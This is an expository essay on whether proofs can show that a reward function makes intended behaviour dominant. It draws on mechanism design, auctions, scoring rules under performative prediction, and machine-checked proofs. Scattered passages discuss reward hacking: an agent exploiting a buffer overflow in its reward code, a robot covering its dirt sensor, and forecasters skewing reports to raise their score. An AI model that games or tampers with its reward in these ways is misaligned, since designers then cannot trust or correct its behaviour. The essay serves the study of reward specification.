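# Proving that intended behaviour dominates under a reward function, and where such proofs fail

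## What it means to prove that intended behaviour dominates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal called reward. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to events, and training searches for behaviour with a high total. The behaviour with the highest total may not be the one the designer intended. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

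A designer can try to rule this out by proving that the intended behaviour earns at least as much reward as anything else the agent could do. Economists have long proved theorems of this kind in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested people produce a desired outcome. Whether reward designers can do the same depends a good deal on which claim they want to prove, since "the intended behaviour is best" can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others.

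### States, policies and return

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so a state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a random mix of actions, in each state.

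Take a robot in a room. The room is either dirty or clean, and at every step the robot may clean or wait. Cleaning a dirty room makes it clean, waiting changes nothing, and a clean room stays clean. The robot earns 1 at the step on which it removes the dirt and 0 at every other step. The designer wants it to clean straight away. (Policies that differ only in what the robot does once the room is clean count as one policy here, since no reward depends on the difference.)

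A policy's return is the expected sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor once for every step of delay. For the robot that factor is 0.9, so the return is r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 0.81r₃ + …. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the technical reason for discounting, which is that the total reward in a task without an end can be infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to exactly 10. For the robot, the more important effect is that delaying cleaning lowers the return. Cleaning at once returns 1, cleaning after one idle step returns 0.9, cleaning after two returns 0.81, and never cleaning returns 0.

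Let J(π, e) be the return of policy π in environment e, where the environment consists of the transition model and the starting state. The reward function is the same in every environment. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) similarly separates the goal from the environment. It defines a goal as a preference over histories, without reference to the environment, which only limits which histories can occur. It also covers the case where a designer has the goal and a separate agent maximises the reward. Intended behaviour needs to be proved dominant only because the designer and the agent are separate.

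### Optimal, optimal with a margin, dominant

The weakest reading is that the intended policy is optimal in one known environment e, meaning that J(intended, e) ≥ J(other, e) for every other policy. This allows ties, so a perfect maximiser could follow a policy other than the intended one. For example, if the robot's discount factor is raised from 0.9 to 1, cleaning at once is still optimal, but so is cleaning after a thousand idle steps, because both now return 1.

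Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, met this problem when studying how an outsider with a limited budget could steer an agent by adding rewards to an MDP. They added the constraint that, in every state, the value of the intended action must exceed the value of any other action by at least a small constant ε. The same idea applied to the whole return gives the margin, which is the gap between J(intended, e) and the return of the best alternative. If the returns computed in the model are each wrong by less than half the margin, the intended policy still has the highest true return.

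The margin depends on which policies the proof compares, so it means little unless that set is specified. If the only alternative is "always wait", cleaning at once has a margin of 1. If the set also includes policies that wait for a while and then clean, the margin falls to 0.1, since the best of them returns 0.9. If it includes randomised policies as well, the margin falls to zero. A robot that cleans with probability p at each step until the room is clean has a return of p/(0.1 + 0.9p), which is about 0.999 for p = 0.99 and approaches 1 as p does. Cleaning at once is still the unique best policy, but other policies' returns can be arbitrarily close to its own.

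Both of these claims concern a single environment, and designers rarely know which one they will get. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe the usual course of events: the designer checks that the reward leads to the right behaviour in some particular training scenarios, and the agent later meets new ones, such as a new type of terrain, where maximising the same reward leads somewhere else. The third claim is meant for this situation. The intended policy dominates if

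J(intended, e) ≥ J(other, e) for every other policy in the policy set and every environment e in a stated class,

and if, against each alternative, the inequality is strict in at least one of those environments. The intended policy has to stay the same throughout. It is not enough that each environment has some good policy of its own.

A simple proof of this kind works for the robot. Suppose each cleaning attempt succeeds with the same probability q, and the designer doesn't know q. Chance determines which attempt succeeds first. Say it is the third. A robot that tries at every step makes its third attempt at step three, and no policy can make a third attempt sooner. Trying at every step therefore collects the reward at least as early as any alternative, for every q. When q is 0, all policies tie at 0, and when q is one half, any policy that might idle in front of the dirt does strictly worse.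 So persistent cleaning dominates over this class. It no longer dominates if the class also includes an environment where an attempt with a cold motor burns the motor out, because cleaning at once returns 0 there, while waiting one step first returns 0.9.

Dominance is also a stronger requirement than doing best in the worst case, the standard engineers more often apply when they do not know the transition model. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The first leads to a state worth 10 with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. The second leads to the good state with probability exactly 0.7. A planner who assumes the midpoint, 0.75, picks the first action, and a planner who guards against the worst case picks the second. Neither action dominates, because the first has an expected value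 of 6 at one end of the range and 9 at the other, while the second always has an expected value of 7. Many decision problems have no dominant policy, but if the policy set is finite, some policy always does best in the worst case.

### What stands in for the other bidders

The definition of dominance comes from game theory, where the uncertainty is about what the other players will do. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives the standard definition, in which one strategy dominates another if its payoff is at least as high whatever the other players do, and strictly higher in at least one case. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding what the item is worth to you dominates every other bid.

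When there is only one agent and the environment is known, "whatever the others do" covers a single case, so dominance is the same as optimality. For a claim as strong as the auction result, the proof must vary something else, so the unknown dynamics, e, replace the rival bids in the inequality. This substitution has precedent. Garrido-Merchán shows that planning against the worst transition model in a set uses the same equation as a two-player zero-sum game in which the opponent picks the transition probabilities.

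Even after this substitution, the two cases differ in a way that causes much of the trouble with such proofs. The rules of an auction allow a rival only to name a price, so the auctioneer knows every possible bid. The designer doesn't set the rules for friction or worn brushes, so the class of environments in a dominance proof is the designer's guess about what the world might do.

### Reward design as mechanism design

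In the monograph's section on mechanism design, Garrido-Merchán describes writing a reward function as a mechanism design problem with one agent. The reward function corresponds to the payment rule, the optimal policy to the equilibrium, and the designer's specification to the social choice function, which is the outcome the rules are supposed to bring about. Reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, corresponds to a failure of incentive compatibility, the property that honest or obedient behaviour is a best choice for the participant.

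Reward design has the same logical structure as mechanism design. The designer commits to a rule, the agent responds with whatever does best under it, and the designer succeeds if that response is the intended one. Garrido-Merchán infers that everything mechanism designers know about the limits of rules also applies to reward engineering, but this inference seems hasty. The two impossibility results that the monograph cites in support, by Arrow and by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, concern rules that combine the rankings of several people. They apply to the monograph's own example, a reward model fitted to the judgements of many annotators, but not to a single designer who writes a reward for one robot.

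The two fields differ most plainly over payment. Economists worry about what incentives cost. Monderer and Tennenholtz ask how cheaply an outsider can make a desired outcome dominant by promising money, and find that sometimes the outsider pays nothing. For example, suppose two agents each choose between a fast service worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and sharing a service halves its value. The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both pick the fast service, and the second agent 10 if both pick the slow one. The fast service is now dominant for the first agent and the slow one for the second, so they choose different services and the outsider owes nothing. With only one agent, no one else's choice can release the outsider from the promise, so the outsider must pay at least what the agent would gain by choosing its favourite alternative instead.

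This question may not arise for artificial agents. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out that a reward to an AI agent need not cost any money and has no upper bound. In a fully known MDP, giving a reward of 1 for the intended action in every state and 0 for everything else works. But the designer must know the right action in every state beforehand and be able to observe which action the agent took, so the difficulty is mostly in the designer's knowledge rather than the budget.

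The parallel with mechanism design is weakened further because there is only one agent, and it acts without reporting anything. Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, describe the core of mechanism design as eliciting private information so that a central authority can make the right decision. An auctioneer, for example, asks for bids and then allocates the item, whereas the cleaning robot makes no bid and does the cleaning itself. Theorems about truthful reporting apply little to such an agent until it has something to conceal. Bergemann and colleagues study that case. Their agents have preferences and abilities unknown to the designer, and a mechanism has to get them to report these honestly and then to obey.

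Economics offers an alternative parallel that doesn't involve reports. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models the agent as a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that such a worker shifts effort towards the tasks that are easy to measure, and the 2026 paper concludes that reward hacking is inevitable whenever the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation. This model describes a poorly measured goal better than the auction does. But its conclusion depends on a gap between the objective and what is measured, and the robot's small world has no such gap because the reward records the one thing the designer cares about.

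The difference that most weakens dominance proofs concerns the list of moves. Leonid Hurwicz (2007), a founder of mechanism design, made it the subject of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He observes that a mechanism defines the legal moves and their consequences, but people actually play a "true game" that also contains illegal moves. An equilibrium among legal strategies is not self-enforcing, because a player who gains nothing by switching to another legal strategy may still gain by cheating. Enforcement succeeds in the strong sense when some legal strategy dominates every illegal one. Courts and inspectors provide this enforcement for auctions, and economists can often take them for granted.

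A reward designer cannot remove actions from the agent's options. The action list in an MDP describes the agent, and leaving an action off the list does not stop the agent from taking it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical agent that discovers a buffer overflow, a memory error it can exploit, in the program that computes its reward. The designer sees this as a bug, but for an agent that maximises reward, exploiting it is another way of getting reward, no different in kind from doing the task. In this respect the reward designer is less like an auctioneer than like Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider, who can add payments to a game but cannot remove strategies from it.

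### Five assumptions behind a dominance proof

A theorem to the effect that the robot should clean at once, and will, rests on five assumptions.

1. The policy set contains every alternative that matters. A larger set is harder to handle, above all when the reward in use is only a proxy for what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that over all randomised policies, trivial cases aside, a proxy and a true reward always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, which makes the proxy hackable.

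2. The real transition model belongs to the class that the proof covers. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) counts it among the ordinary presuppositions of reward design that the states and actions stay stable over time and fit the real dynamics of the domain.

3. The action list is complete. If the robot can also tip its dustbin out onto the floor, it has an unlisted action, and the proof never compared any policy that uses it.

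4. The agent cannot tamper with the computation of the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* makes this true by definition, by counting whatever computes the reward as part of the environment and beyond the agent's power to change at will. On a real robot the reward comes from a grader, perhaps a dirt sensor, and the robot may be able to cover it.

5. The agent maximises the reward. Zhang and Parkes simply assume an agent that can solve its planning problem and then acts on the solution. A trained system may fall short of the maximum, or may have come out of training with some other aim, and then a correct ranking of policies by reward does not settle which of them it will follow.

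## How mechanism designers prove that honesty is the best strategy

Two of the best-known theorems in mechanism design have proofs short enough to check line by line. William Vickrey proved the first in 1961, showing that truthful bidding is dominant in a second-price auction. The second concerns the quadratic scoring rule, a formula for paying a forecaster. This rule is more like a reward function than the auction is, because it pays a single agent who has no rivals. Both theorems are correct, but each proof has identifiable lines that depend on facts about the world. For the scoring rule, changing one of those facts can make the honest report the worst choice.

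### Truthful bidding in a second-price auction

The winner pays the second-highest bid and the losers pay nothing. In Garrido-Merchán's example, the item is worth 10 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is 7. A truthful bid of 10 wins, costs 7 and leaves a surplus of 3. A bid of 12 also wins at a price of 7, so exaggerating gains nothing, while a bid of 5 loses the item and forgoes the surplus. If the item is instead worth only 5, the truthful bid loses and earns 0, whereas a bid of 8 wins, costs 7 and leaves the bidder 2 worse off.

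These numbers cover only one rival bid. For the general proof, let v be what the item is worth to the bidder and m the highest rival bid.

1. Whatever the bidder does, it either wins and pays m, or loses and pays nothing.
2. Winning is worth v − m and losing is worth 0.
3. The bidder's own bid changes neither v nor m, so the most it can earn is the larger of v − m and 0.
4. A bid of v wins when v is above m and loses when v is below m, so it earns that larger amount either way. When v equals m, winning and losing are both worth 0.
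5. Take any other bid b. If m lies between b and v, then b either loses an item worth more than its price or wins one worth less. Bidding v does strictly better in that case, so it dominates b.
6. The bidder therefore bids v.

Line 1 assumes that the bidder can only name one price and that the auctioneer applies the rules as written. A bidder who can enter under several names, or use bids to signal to rivals, has moves that this line omits. Line 2 assumes that the bidder cares only about the item and the price, which excludes someone who would pay to see a particular competitor lose. Line 3 fails if rivals see the bid and respond to it. Line 6 assumes that the bidder works out the best bid and makes it, which people in truthful mechanisms do not always do. The cleaning robot example relied on all of these assumptions except line 2's.

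The theorem shows that honest bidding is dominant, but not that it beats other bids by any minimum amount. A bidder who values an item at 10 and bids 9.99 gives up at most 0.01 compared with bidding 10, and usually gives up nothing.

According to Garrido-Merchán, the proof works because the bid decides whether the bidder wins but has no effect on the price. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this to many items by charging each participant the value that the others lose because it takes part. In Garrido-Merchán's example, one bidder values item A at 6, another values item B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but has no use for either item alone. The best allocation gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total of 11. Without the first bidder, the others could have had a total of 9. They get 5, so the first bidder pays 4. By the same reasoning, the second pays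 3 and the third pays nothing.

Honesty is dominant here too. A participant's payoff is its own value for the outcome, plus everyone else's reported value for it, minus an amount that its own report cannot change. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. If the participant reports honestly, this total equals the part of its payoff that it can influence, so the mechanism already maximises its payoff. However, *Budget Imbalance Criteria for Auctions* (2014) proves that for a wide class of auctions, including Vickrey's, no version has payments that sum to zero for every set of bids, so someone outside the bidding has to absorb any difference.

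### The revelation principle, and voting without payments

The revelation principle lets economists concentrate on mechanisms where people report the truth. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone. Then there is another mechanism with the same outcomes in which participants state their private information, and honest statements form an equilibrium.

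The proof is by construction. Suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and their values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Bidding full value would leave the winner no surplus, and in equilibrium each bids half its value. A new auction can be built by having each bidder report its value to a machine that bids half the reported amount. If a bidder could gain by misreporting its value, it could have gained in the original auction by bidding something other than half its value, which the equilibrium rules out. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new auction.

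Honesty in this example is best only on average, and only if the other bidder is honest too. The construction makes honesty dominant only if the original strategies were dominant. It also inherits any omissions in the original analysis, so a bidder who could have bribed the old auctioneer can bribe the new one. Garrido-Merchán takes the principle to mean that a reward designer may assume agents behave as specified and rely entirely on the rules to make them do so. This is fair only once somebody has found rules with the desired equilibrium, because the principle does not guarantee that such rules exist.

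Without payments, mechanism designers often cannot prove that honesty is the best strategy. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns deterministic voting rules with at least three possible outcomes, where voters may rank the outcomes in any order. If every outcome can win and no single voter always gets their way, then some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting. For example, suppose nine voters choose by plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. Four vote for A, four vote for B, and the ninth ranks C first, B second and A last. If the ninth voter honestly votes for C, A and B tie and A wins. If they vote for B instead, B wins, which they prefer. A different rule may change when misreporting helps, but no rule that meets the theorem's conditions can prevent it entirely. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short direct proof, modelled on Amartya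 Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem.

Auctions escape the impossibility result for voting rules because their participants cannot rank outcomes in just any order. An auction outcome includes a payment, and line 2 of the auction proof assumes that everyone prefers to pay less. Reward is a payment in this sense, so the designer of a reward function can use payments, which voting rules lack.

### Paying a forecaster for an honest probability

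A forecaster reports a probability q that an event will happen. The quadratic scoring rule, also called the Brier score, gives a reward of 1 minus the squared error, which is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. The forecaster knows the event's true probability, p.

1. The expected reward is p(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)(1 − q²).
2. Multiplying out gives 1 − q² + 2pq − p.
3. Completing the square gives 1 − (q − p)² − p(1 − p).
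4. The last term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the report. The forecaster controls only (q − p)², which is 0 when q = p and positive otherwise.
5. The forecaster therefore reports p, and no other report does as well.

If p is 0.7, an honest report scores 0.79 on average, a report of 0.9 scores 0.75, and a report of 1 scores 0.70. A rule is strictly proper if, whatever p is, the honest report scores higher on average than any other. The logarithmic score, which equals the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

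Some of the assumptions resemble those of the auction. Line 1 holds only if somebody observes the event and records it correctly, and if the report is the only thing the forecaster does. Line 5 holds only if the forecaster maximises the expected reward. In one respect the result is more useful than Vickrey's, because misreporting by d always lowers the expected reward by exactly d², so a forecaster who comes close to the maximum must be nearly honest. For example, a forecaster whose expected reward is within 0.01 of the maximum must have reported within 0.1 of the truth, whereas a bidder in Vickrey's auction can bid far from their true value and lose nothing.

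Line 4 relies on the proof's most important assumption, that p stays the same whatever the forecaster says. Otherwise the term p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the event is, would not drop out of the comparison. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of this condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption.

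### When the forecast changes the event

Suppose that people read the forecast and act on it, so that the event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.6q. Exactly one report is self-consistent, meaning that it is true once the forecaster has made it. That report is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Lines 1 to 3 of the proof still hold, with 0.2 + 0.6q in place of p, and they give these rewards:

| Report q | Resulting probability p | Inaccuracy (q − p)² | Unpredictability p(1 − p) | Expected reward |
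|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.7625 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.7625 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The expected reward simplifies to 0.75 + 0.2(q − 0.5)², so the honest report earns less than any other. By reporting 1, the forecaster loses 0.04 in accuracy but gains 0.09 by making the event more predictable. The reward formula is the same and the forecaster has no new options, but the theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that p is constant, and here p depends on the report.

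*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies linear influence of this kind, where the probability moves by some fraction α of any change in the report. In the table, α is 0.6. If the self-consistent report is 0.5, the same algebra gives a report of q an expected reward of 0.75 + (2α − 1)(q − 0.5)², so the honest report has the highest expected reward when α is below one half and the lowest when α is above it. This threshold applies only when the self-consistent report is 0.5. If it is 0.8 and α is only 0.1, the best report is 0.8375, which produces a probability of about 0.804. The forecaster then overstates the probability by a little over three percentage points, exactly the maximum error allowed by the paper's general bound for the quadratic rule.

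Switching to another scoring rule does not fully avoid the problem. For every strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct an influence under which only one report is self-consistent but some other report scores higher. They also prove that if the influence is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly between the extremes is both self-consistent and optimal. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear influences, the optimal report was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it brought about.

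A designer may also want more than self-consistency. In their example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, readers' reactions make forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% self-consistent. Under the quadratic rule, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.91, while 60% scores 0.76. The rule therefore favours the two predictable futures over the uncertain one, but gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the 10% future, in which the bank probably survives, to the 90% one.

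### What can be recovered, and what it takes

Changing the scoring rule can repair some of the damage. For events with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the best report is as close to self-consistent as the designer likes. These rules use exponentials and penalise errors very unevenly. They may penalise a small error near a probability of two thirds millions of times more than the same error near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has exponentially uneven penalties. With three or more outcomes, the guarantee is impossible, and when influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model with two outcomes and finds a simple class of rules that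 removes the incentive to manipulate.

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of many infections that prompts social distancing and so prevents them. No single forecast can be right, but the forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. If the forecast affects infections only through the decision to impose distancing, these conditional forecasts stay true whatever the forecaster says.

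The forecaster can now influence the decision. Othman and Sandholm devised the standard example in 2010. One action succeeds half the time, another a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the better forecast. If the forecasts are honest, the decision-maker picks the first action and the forecaster earns 0.75 under the quadratic rule. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the forecaster earns 0.8125 on average. The false forecast is never tested because the decision-maker doesn't take the first action. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules cannot prevent this in general.

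Their remedies change what the forecaster is rewarded for. One is to give it a reward equal to the utility the decision-maker actually receives, which removes any reason to recommend a worse action. If the designer knows that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than some amount Δ, adding a conventional score worth at most Δ makes the forecast for the chosen action accurate as well. The margin ensures that the score is too small to change which action is best. But this remedy requires a formula for the decision-maker's utility, which is what a reward designer was trying to write in the first place. Hudson (2024) objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often cannot specify one.

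Boeken and colleagues also propose charging the forecaster only for inaccuracy. In the example from the table, the charge would be (q − p)² = 0.16(q − 0.5)², which is lowest at the honest report even though the forecast strongly influences the outcome. The payer doesn't know p, but can estimate the charge without bias from repeated outcomes. This requires at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs, which a one-off event can't provide.

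Hudson instead uses competition. Each forecaster earns its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the scores sum to zero. A forecaster who steers the decision towards an action with a predictable outcome raises everyone's accuracy, so the gain cancels. Hudson proves that every equilibrium leads to the best action if there are two or more forecasters, they know the true probabilities, and the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. This restores for forecasters something like the independence that the second-price auction gets from rival bids, but the proof relies on equilibrium rather than dominance.

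Another option is to keep the rule and change how the forecaster learns. Suppose it treats past outcomes as fixed data, ignoring its influence on them, fits its next report to them, and repeats. If it starts by reporting 0.9 in the example above, the event happens with probability 0.74, so the next report is 0.74, then 0.644, then about 0.586, and the sequence approaches 0.5, where the report equals the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures end at or near self-consistent reports. Under the same reward and in the same setting, a forecaster that took its influence into account would report 0 or 1.

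### What a proof checker certifies

Computers are now very good at catching errors in a proof, as distinct from errors in its assumptions. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a theorem only when every step of its proof follows from stated definitions and premises by fixed rules. *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (2013) used Vickrey's theorem to test four of these systems, including Isabelle. Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2016) present an Isabelle proof of the theorem in detail in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*. They began from a textbook proof that works through underbidding but covers overbidding only by appeal to a "symmetric argument". A computer needs that argument in full, so they split the proof into four cases, according to whether the truthful bid wins and whether the alternative bid wins. The resulting 404 lines of code state premises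 that a reader of the textbook might overlook, namely that values are non-negative and that there is more than one bidder.

*Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) applied Isabelle to auctions of several items and generated runnable programs from the checked definitions. Related work in Isabelle proved, for example, that prices are never negative and that the auction sells only available goods. In *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (2015), Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues point out that such properties don't cover incentives, and they give the first machine-checked proof that VCG is truthful.

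Their method checks whether a mechanism is truthful by comparing two runs of a program that computes one participant's payoff. The participant's true value is the same in both runs, but the participant reports that value in the first and may report anything in the second. The mechanism is truthful if the first payoff is always at least as high as the second. They also used this method to verify a far more complicated mechanism, which turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into one where honesty is best on average over the other participants' values. Automatic solvers handled all but three of the steps, which the researchers proved by hand with other proof assistants.

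Since then the work has grown quickly. Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EconCSLib*, describe a library for the proof assistant Lean with over 1,300 checked theorems and lemmas, including results on Vickrey's auction, VCG and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Garg (2026), in an independent project also called *EconCSLib*, reports 20 research papers fully formalised in Lean code written by a language model. Garg notes that Lean can check that a formal statement follows from its premises, but not that the statement means what the researcher intended. Most errors occurred in translating the intended meaning into the formal statement. In one paper, a strict inequality needed an unstated assumption that certain probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

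Checking a proof by machine exposes an unstated assumption that the proof needs, because the proof fails without it, but it does not expose a move that the model leaves out. In the Lean code of Bei and colleagues, a game consists of a set of strategies for each player and a rule that assigns payoffs, and a deviation swaps one strategy for another from the same set. Kerber and colleagues' Isabelle theorem likewise compares the truthful bid only with other admissible bids. The theorem has no way to express bribing the auctioneer, so the proof is valid but does not cover bribery.

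The scoring rule has the same gap. Lean or Isabelle would accept a proof that honesty is best for every fixed p, and would reject any proof of it for p = 0.2 + 0.6q, where it is false. Someone still has to find out which case describes the readers of the forecast. Kerber and colleagues suspect that the greater errors in economics come from poor modelling rather than mistaken proofs. A checker could certify that a model lists every move only by comparing it with a complete list, and a designer who had that list would already have included it in the model.

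## Designing a reward when the environment is fully known

A designer who knows the right action in every state can reward the action itself. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) does this with a reward of 0 when the agent takes a right action and −1 when it takes any other. No policy can return more than 0, because no reward is positive. A policy that takes only right actions returns 0, and a policy that takes a wrong action in a state it can reach returns less. Under this reward the cleaning robot returns 0 if it cleans at once, −1 if it waits one step first, and −10 if it waits forever. Skalse and colleagues use a similar construction to show that every policy is optimal under some reward, and that a deterministic policy, one that never randomises, can be the only optimal one.

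The proof is this short because the designer has already worked out the right action in every state. A robot on a floor of 20 tiles, each clean or dirty, can be in 20 × 2²⁰ states, or about 21 million. If a compact rule gives the right action in all of them, the designer could program that rule into the robot and do without a reward. Bowling and colleagues raise a related objection to defining goals as behaviour, which is that the agent then has little use for intelligence except to carry out a policy the goal already contains. Rewarding actions still makes sense where judging an action is easier than producing it.

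The reward can also misrank agents that fall short of the optimum. Skalse and Abate consider optimality alone a weak notion of a task, because the optimal policy is often impossible to find in a complex environment, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. A reward of 0 or −1 counts mistakes but ignores their severity. If the robot could also smash a vase, doing so at the first step and then cleaning would give a higher return (−1) than harmlessly pausing for two steps (−1.9). The designer could set a larger penalty for smashing the vase, but would then have to know how bad each mistake is as well as which actions are right.

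### Every reward that makes a policy optimal

Often the designer can see the state of the room but not what the robot did to it, so the reward has to depend on the state alone. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards then make a given policy optimal. They were interested in the reverse problem, inferring a reward from observed behaviour, but the answer serves a designer equally well. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

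(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, I is the identity matrix, P₁ holds the transition probabilities under the intended actions, and Pₐ holds those under action a. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the inequality from the standard test for optimality:

1. Let V list the return from each state under the intended policy. Then V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.
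2. The policy is optimal exactly when the agent cannot gain, in any state, by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy.
3. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so they differ only in where they lead. The condition is therefore P₁V ≥ PₐV.

The inequality means that the intended action must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one any other action would lead to. For the cleaning robot, suppose each step in a clean room earns a reward of c and each step in a dirty room earns d. With a discount factor of 0.9, a clean room has value 10c and a dirty one has value d + 9c, so the designer only has to ensure that c ≥ d.

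A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequality, since it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. This is a problem when inferring a reward, and Ng and Russell add a preference for rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. A designer can rule out the zero reward by requiring a strict inequality, but sometimes no reward that depends only on the state can satisfy one. Suppose the robot can clean with a dry brush or a wet mop, the mop damages the floor, and the state records only dirt. Both tools lead to the same next state, so the two sides of the inequality are always equal and no such reward can make the robot prefer the brush.

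If the reward can depend on actions as well, the suitable rewards have a simple form. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives it for tasks of fixed length. The discounted version is

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state) − A(s, a),

where V can be any function of the state, and A is 0 for the intended action and 0 or more for every other. Over a whole run the V terms add up to V at the starting state, whatever the agent does, so they drop out of any comparison between policies. What remains is a direct payment: nothing for the intended action and a charge of A for anything else. The robot's original reward, 1 for removing the dirt, has this form, with V equal to 1 in a dirty room and 0 in a clean one. The charge for each step of waiting comes to 0.1. However, the V terms cancel only if the designer used the correct transition probabilities to work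 them out.

### Sets of acceptable policies

Designers would often be happy with any of several behaviours. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let the designer name a set of acceptable deterministic policies, then look for a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other deterministic policy strictly worse.

The method relies on return being linear in the reward. Each action in each state has a count, which is how often the policy is expected to take that action there, with later occasions discounted. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same counts to describe the rewards that make a given policy optimal, which are those for which no other achievable counts give a higher return. These rewards form a cone, so the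 sum of any two of them also makes the policy optimal.

Knowing the environment fixes the counts, so the designer's requirements become linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards. The designer can then use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, to look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and put the others below it by as large a gap as possible. The rewards need fixed bounds, because otherwise multiplying them all by ten would multiply the gap by ten. If the largest gap is zero, no suitable reward exists.

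Abel and colleagues need constraints only for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With 20 states and 3 actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, too many to write a constraint for every unacceptable one. If only one policy is acceptable, the fringe contains 40 policies.

An agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. If every acceptable policy has a higher return than every fringe policy, then no optimal policy can be unacceptable, because an improving path to it from an acceptable policy would have to pass through the fringe, where returns are lower. Any unacceptable policy therefore has an improving path into the acceptable set, and the last policy on that path before it enters the set is a fringe policy. The unacceptable policy's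 return is no higher than that fringe policy's, so it is lower than every acceptable policy's.

The computation takes polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the environment and the list of acceptable policies grow. This depends on the designer being free to choose any real numbers as rewards. If the rewards must come from a fixed finite list, Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem in which the designer ranks policies is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

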